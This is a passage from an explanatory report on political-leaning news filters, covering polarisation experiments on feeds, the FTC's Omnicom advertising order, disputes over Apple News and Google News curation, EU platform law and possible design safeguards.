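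The result is weaker than it looks. Bram measured four attitudes for each of four stories, which makes 16 comparisons, and on average about one in 20 comparisons will look significant by chance. None of the 16 overall averages passed the stricter test that allows for this. The effects of the Cuban story appeared only when Bram analyzed the parties separately. Among the 642 people known to have opened the newsletter, the change in Republicans' views narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. Right-leaning outlets had covered the story, so it wasn't opposing news for Republicans, and a conservative threshold would not have hidden it.

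Stray and colleagues tried something close to Bram's idea about surprise. For one group, the extension replaced political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes, such as liberals taking conservative positions. Affective polarisation fell slightly in that group, but not by enough to rule out chance.

### Feelings about the other party

In Levy's experiment, offering people news outlets from the opposing side slightly narrowed the gap in how warmly they felt toward the two parties, but did not change their political opinions. On a feeling thermometer, that gap was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered outlets from their own side. The reduction was 0.96 degrees for those who followed an outlet because of the offer.

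That comparison can't show whether opposing news reduced hostility or agreeable news increased it. Levy's comparisons with the control group suggest that opposing news reduced it, but they are less reliable because the control group was more likely to finish the final survey. If they are right, seeing more news from her own side would do the woman with the news app little harm, while hiding the other side's news would deprive her of a small benefit. Facebook may also have limited the effect, because it showed people substantially fewer posts from the opposing outlets they had followed than from the agreeable ones.

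An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In a study published in 2018, Bail and colleagues gave participants incentives to follow a Twitter bot that reposted messages from influential accounts on the other side (*Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media*, 2021). The exposure increased polarisation, according to *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*.

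The review contrasts this with Levy's result and notes that Levy used news outlets. People may react quite differently to a report in an opposing newspaper than to a post by a prominent opponent. *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* also mentions a series of survey experiments by Guess and Coppock that found no sign that opposing views backfire.

Defenders of thresholds could still cite the Twitter result to argue that, if posts from opponents make people more hostile, hiding them might help readers. An experiment on X suggests that whether it helps depends on which posts the filter hides.

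In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025, reordered the For You feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which first picked out the political posts. It then checked each of these for eight things:

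- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep socially apart from opponents
- a biased reading of politicised facts

A post met the threshold if it showed at least four of the eight. The threshold is much like the one in the news app, but the scale measures hostility and contempt for democracy, and posts from either party can meet it. About a tenth of the posts participants normally saw met it.

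The experiment ran for ten days, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. The extension then moved posts over the threshold far down the feed for some participants, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91 percent compared with their control group. For others, it added about 11 such posts a day, all from the participant's own political side. The people who saw fewer ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The effect was much the same for Democrats and Republicans. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

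The added posts made participants colder towards the other party, even though they came from people the participants agreed with. A leaning threshold would have let all of those posts through. Tracy Chou needed a filter for abuse rather than leaning, and readers who want to feel less hostile seem to need one for hostility. A hostility filter may also be easier to build, because the model's ratings of these posts matched those of trained annotators about as well as the annotators' ratings matched one another.

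Stray and colleagues found smaller effects over a longer period. Across their five changed feeds, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, because people felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Two of the feeds had a significant effect individually. One moved up thoughtful, compassionate posts and moved down insulting or outraged ones. The other was the feed with added news, though its users hadn't learned more from it.

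| Study | Change to the news or feed | Length | Effect on a 0 to 100 thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Offer to follow opposing rather than agreeable outlets | Two months | Gap between parties 0.6 smaller |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | One week | Other party 2.1 warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts from own side added | One week | Other party 2.5 colder |
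| Stray and colleagues | Average of five changed feeds | Up to six months | Gap between parties 1.5 smaller |

In the US, the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so a 1.5-degree reduction undoes about two and a half years of growth. But the effect on Stray and colleagues' overall index of affective polarisation was tiny, at 0.027 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues reported no effect, with estimates for most attitudes within 0.03 of zero, so the two results are closer than "an effect" and "no effect" suggest. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change in affective polarisation on X, even though opinions there had changed.

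People whose feeds had added news or posts that broke party stereotypes reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms than the control group did. A company that judged features by how much users liked them might drop the added news and keep the threshold.

### How long the effects last, and for whom

Two months after the experiment with CNN, most of the Fox viewers had returned to Fox and to their old opinions. Broockman and Kalla describe a favourite network as continually renewing its viewers' beliefs. If they're right, a threshold may mainly keep a reader's views from changing. Surveys taken before and after she set it would show the same views and miss the occasions when she might have changed her mind. An experiment could detect this effect only if it ran long enough to include an event that one side's outlets preferred not to report.

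Most of the experiments were much shorter than that. Piccardi and colleagues ran their follow-up survey the day after their experiment ended. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts said they were less angry and less sad, but the difference was no longer significant by the final survey. Nobody checked whether the two extra degrees of warmth lasted.

Stray and colleagues ran their experiment for up to six months. They think that was long enough for the effects to settle, because users generally take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. But of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the last survey. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so the real effect of changing the algorithm could be larger.

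The participants were often unusual. Of the Fox viewers, 92 percent called themselves Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), and all of them had said they were willing to watch CNN for money. They don't represent Americans in general, but that is less of a problem for this question, since committed partisans are the people most likely to set a threshold. Broockman and Kalla could afford to test only one direction and chose Fox viewers because Trump was president, so no matching group of CNN viewers watched Fox for a month. Bram's participants, by contrast, had signed up for a newsletter about the stories their own side ignores. They may have been unusually willing to change their minds, and they are also the readers least likely to want a threshold.

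Each of these experiments changed the news for only a tiny fraction of the public. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, because journalists and politicians would adapt their posts to the new ranking. The same could happen with thresholds. If millions of left-leaning readers hid right-leaning news, conservative outlets would lose most of their readers on the left and have less reason to write anything those readers might find fair.

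## Who sets the threshold, and what limits misuse

Conservative outlets would lose the same readers whether those readers filtered out right-leaning news themselves or one platform hid it from everybody, but most readers would never find out about the platform's filter. The woman who set her threshold at 3 knows about her filter and can switch it off. The table shows how that changes when someone else sets the threshold.

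| Who sets it | Who knows | Who can undo it | Who is harmed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | She does, but the hidden publishers don't | She can, in seconds | Mainly herself, unless millions do the same |
| An app's default | Anyone who opens the settings | Any reader who finds the setting | Readers who never look, and publishers |
| A platform, for all users | Perhaps only its staff | The company | Publishers and the public |
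| An employer or school | Its technical staff and the filter's supplier | Administrators, or a court | People with no other connection |
| An advertiser | The advertiser and its agency | The advertiser | Publishers, which lose income |
| A government | Everyone, if it publishes the rule | Legislators or a court | Publishers and the public |

Readers can change a default, but it behaves more like a platform's rule. Suppose a million people use the news app and 5 percent ever open its settings. If the filter starts switched off, at most 50,000 people will hide anything. If it starts at 3, at least 950,000 will. Meta reversed its default for political posts on Instagram and Threads in 2025, but that setting filtered by topic. No large platform has announced a default based on left and right.

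Cases of an employer or school blocking news by leaning score are hard to find. Fukuyama's coalition of universities was hypothetical, and it would have judged credibility rather than leaning. The closest documented case concerns viewpoint but not news. In *PFLAG v. Camdenton* (2012), a federal court in Missouri ordered a school district to stop using a web filter that blocked sites supportive of gay people but allowed hostile ones. The filter put the supportive sites under "sexuality" and the hostile sites under "religion". An outside supplier had drawn up these categories, and students couldn't change them.

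Governments don't seem to need a scale to block outlets either. When the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, it named them in a published regulation and gave wartime propaganda as the reason.

### Advertisers and the Omnicom condition

An advertiser's threshold doesn't remove any articles. Companies usually buy online advertising through agencies, which place ads across thousands of sites and keep *exclusion lists* of sites to avoid. If an agency excluded every outlet above 3, readers could still open all 25 of the morning's right-leaning articles, but the publishers would earn less from them and might eventually produce fewer.

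The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, acted on this worry when Omnicom wanted to buy Interpublic for $13.5 billion. The two companies were the third- and fourth-largest buyers of advertising space in the country, and the FTC expected the merged company to be the world's largest. The FTC (2025) alleged that advertising agencies had coordinated, partly through industry associations, on which sites to deny advertising. Omnicom and Interpublic settled without admitting they had broken the law.

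The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 26 September 2025, lasts ten years. Omnicom may not steer clients' spending, or use lists or ratings of publishers, on any of three grounds:

- political or ideological viewpoints, including a judgement that a publisher spreads "misinformation" or shows "bias"
- journalistic standards set by an outside body
- commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion.

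Fraudulent content is exempt. Any list that a client expressly asks for is also exempt, as long as Omnicom doesn't offer it to another client.

A shoe company can therefore still keep its advertisements off outlets above 3, but Omnicom can't make that choice for its clients or share the shoe company's list. For advertising, the order replaces something like system-set filtering with something like reader-set filtering. Many separate lists probably hurt a publisher less than one shared list, because advertisers will disagree about which outlets to avoid.

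The order the FTC proposed in June 2025 covered only political and ideological viewpoints. The FTC added the wider grounds after Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low score from the ratings company NewsGuard, filed a comment asking it to include NewsGuard, according to the R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites, not their politics, but the final order treats both kinds of score alike. An Omnicom buyer who wants to keep advertisements off a site that repeatedly gets its facts wrong must now wait for each client to ask. Before the order was final, Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* predicted that advertisers might be the biggest losers because agencies would become nervous about advising them at all.

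The FTC has since extended the rule to the rest of the industry. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding since 2018 on a common "Brand Safety Floor", under which sites carrying "misinformation" risked losing all their advertising. All three settled. Havas, which the FTC described as the last of the "Big Six" agencies, settled in June. A federal court approved the orders. They keep the exception for lists that a client requests, according to the law firm Proskauer, and impose monitors for five years.

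NewsGuard (2026) sued the FTC in February 2026, calling the Omnicom condition a "blacklist" and arguing that the government has no right to correct the balance of private speech. It also challenged a sweeping demand for its records, which the FTC later dropped (MediaPost, *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*). The condition remains in force. On 6 October, NewsGuard asked a federal appeals court in Washington to block it, and the judges asked what harm the FTC had done to the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

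Both sides have a point. If the largest agencies did share one list, a handful of people could cut off a publisher's income without its readers knowing. But under the remedy, a government commission decides which ratings a private company may consult, and the outlets that complained about their ratings helped shape the remedy.

### The dispute over Apple News and Google News

The Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group, checks the first 20 stories on Apple News each morning and sorts them by AllSides' ratings of the outlets. According to Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*, the group counted 620 stories in January 2026, of which 440 came from left-leaning outlets, 180 from the centre and none from the right. Donald Trump shared the findings. In February the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Apple's chief executive,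 Tim Cook, to complain about Apple News.

Ferguson conceded that the FTC is not the "speech police" (Fortune, 2026) but said it could act against companies that mislead consumers. It isn't obvious how Apple misled anyone. The letter refers to the Apple News terms of service, but MediaPost's *FTC Chair Warns Apple Over News Curation* notes that the terms don't describe how Apple picks its featured articles.

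An Apple spokesperson told Fox Business that the app carries more than 3,000 publications, including Fox News and the New York Post, and that users can follow or block any of them. This is consistent with the MRC's count, which covered what Apple puts at the top rather than everything a reader can find.

According to *60 to 1*, an MRC study (Moon, 2026), Apple's top stories over a year included 6,849 from outlets that AllSides rates. Of these, 4,832 came from left-leaning outlets and 81 from right-leaning ones. On Google News, right-leaning outlets supplied 239 of 6,317.

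Google calls the group's claims "totally false". In Straight Arrow's *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*, a spokesperson said that the researchers looked once a day from a single account, although Google News updates all day and adapts to each user's interests and location. The MRC's Dan Schneider replied that checking at other times made no meaningful difference. His reply addresses the timing but not the personalization, since a single account can't show what users with other interests or locations see.

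Counting by outlet causes other problems. The Associated Press supplied 54 of January's 620 stories, and Ground News, which takes its labels partly from AllSides, rates it as left. An AP report on a flood therefore counts toward the left's total just as an article attacking Trump does. The Wall Street Journal also supplied 54 stories, and the MRC counted none of them as right-leaning, regardless of their content.

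A count also needs something to compare it with. In 2018 PolitiFact criticised another group's similar study of Google because its chart put the big broadcasters and most other high-volume outlets on the left, so any search engine that favoured large publishers would have looked biased. Apple's editors do seem to favour large publishers. A Tow Center analysis of almost 7,000 of their recommendations, described in CJR (2018), found a strong preference for a few big names. In the January count, six outlets (The Washington Post, the AP, the Journal, NBC News, The Guardian and NPR) supplied 289 of the 620 stories, nearly half.

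That could explain much of the left's lead, but it's unlikely to explain a right-leaning share of only 1 percent, since Fox News and the New York Post are large too. AllSides' own audit, *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026), also found a very small right-leaning share on Apple News in 2025, at 2 percent, but it put the left's share at 50 percent, well below the MRC's 71. Both counts use the same ratings, so their agreement isn't evidence that the ratings are right. It does make it likely that outlets AllSides places on the right hardly ever appear among Apple's top stories.

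The counts can't show why. Apple's editors might dislike conservative outlets, prefer a few familiar newsrooms, or judge reliability in a way that happens to favour one side. In July 2026 the MRC accused Apple and Google of keeping more than 100 critical stories about Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, out of their top feeds. Straight Arrow found no evidence that either company had reviewed and rejected any of those stories.

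The letter may have had some effect. The MRC found eight right-leaning stories among Apple's 560 top stories in February, up from none in January, and NewsBusters interpreted this as a sign that Apple had "blinked" in *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026). The share fell below 1 percent again in March, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News Was Most Radical of Big Four News Apps in March*, so any response to the pressure was brief.

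### What European law requires

European law focuses mainly on telling users how a feed works and letting them change it. Under Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that recommend content must explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria they use, why those criteria matter, and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must let users switch between them at any time, in the part of the service where the feed appears. Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

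Suppose a large platform pushed every outlet above 3 to the bottom of everyone's feed. If that rule strongly affected what people saw, Article 27 would require the platform to disclose it. Article 38 wouldn't stop the platform from ranking half the political spectrum last in this way, because the rule treats every reader alike and needs no profile of anyone.

Articles 27 and 38 don't apply to a browser extension that hides links on one reader's screen. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and the extension does neither. Article 27 also exempts small companies, which probably covers many makers of news filters. It is less clear whether these rules apply to an aggregator that chooses its own news stories, since publishers may not have asked it to store anything.

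Article 20 of the European Media Freedom Act applies from May 2027. It gives people the right to change the settings, including the defaults, of any device or interface that controls access to media services providing programmes, so that they can suit the selection to their own interests. The Act defines programmes as moving images or sounds, so the article covers a television's home screen but apparently not a written-news app. Even where it applies, it doesn't require anyone to build a left-right slider, and it doesn't limit what people may hide with one.

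### Safeguards and what they cost

If the law mostly doesn't regulate a reader's filter, protection against misuse has to come from the filter's design. Researchers have tested hardly any of the usual safeguards on political-leaning thresholds, so the arguments for each are based on reasoning and on experiments with other kinds of feeds.

Telling readers how much the app has hidden, and why, is the easiest safeguard to add. A reader who wants those articles hidden can still hide them, and she can also find and report centre articles that the scoring software misjudged. The reason has to be specific enough for her to dispute, such as "hidden because AllSides rates this outlet 4" rather than "hidden to match your preferences". Cheng and colleagues suggest a tool that would go further by showing people which perspectives they are missing, but it is only a proposal.

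The Omnicom order uses a similar idea. Each year for five years, the company must tell the FTC how many times each publisher appears on its clients' politically based exclusion lists. The publishers and the public don't receive the report. Reporting these counts to a government agency may discourage clients from drawing up lists they are entitled to have, which is not a risk when a reader sees a count on her own screen.

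Ranking or labelling articles instead of removing them keeps every article within reach. Piccardi's team reordered posts on X for this reason. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, who co-led the work, said in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, citing concerns about censorship. She also said that participants basically couldn't notice the reordering, although they saw far fewer of the posts that the extension moved down. So when a platform does the ranking, a low position can be almost as effective as removal at keeping articles from readers, and it is harder to detect because nothing is missing.

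Ranking is a sensible default for readers who set their own filters, but they lose something if the app offers nothing stronger. Someone who gave up The New York Times in exasperation, for example, may not want to see it even at the bottom of the page. Labels restrict readers least, but the GPT-4o experiment suggested that a label can change how readers judge an article, even when the label is wrong.

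Expiry dates deal with forgotten filters, and Meta already uses them for typed requests and snoozed suggestions. A threshold that hid 25 articles a day and lapsed every month would hide about 750 before the reader had to decide again. Nobody seems to have measured whether readers would reconsider or just tap "renew". Expiry is also most inconvenient for people with settled preferences, who must repeat their choice because other people forget theirs. Letting readers choose the period, with "never" among the options, would remove most of that inconvenience but also some of the benefit.

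Exempting major events from the filter requires someone to decide which events are major. Nikita Bier's question about earthquakes is harder for a topic filter than for a leaning threshold, since the woman will still read about an earthquake in the centre and left outlets. She may, however, miss a story that only the right has covered. The two sides dispute the importance of such stories, so a company that ruled on them would be taking sides.

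With a mechanical rule, no one would have to make that ruling. The app could group articles by story, as Ground News does, and show one article whenever the threshold would otherwise hide every article on a story. In the earlier example, where the threshold hid about 750 articles and 57 whole stories, this rule would bring back 57 articles, under 8 percent of what the filter hid. The reader would still see headlines she had asked not to see, so she should be able to turn the rule off. On an app with only one right-leaning source per story, the rule would also let through a lot of trivia.

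Publishing the scoring method, as Verity does with its prompt, doesn't limit readers' choices. An error rate near each threshold would be more useful to readers than the prompt, which doesn't show how often the scores are wrong. Cheng and colleagues propose that outsiders audit ranking systems and that users be able to copy and alter them, then compare the resulting feeds. Most readers wouldn't do this, but a few journalists and researchers would, and the rest could benefit from their findings.

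Disclosing their methods has drawbacks for companies. Publishers can tune their wording to a known method, at least where software scores the text. Disclosure doesn't end disputes either, since NewsGuard describes its criteria as fully disclosed and the FTC pursued it anyway. Companies also have a legal reason not to disclose, at least in the US. Ferguson's case against Apple is weak partly because Apple never said how it chooses its top stories. If a company published a clear account of its method, readers could check it, but a regulator could also use it against the company.
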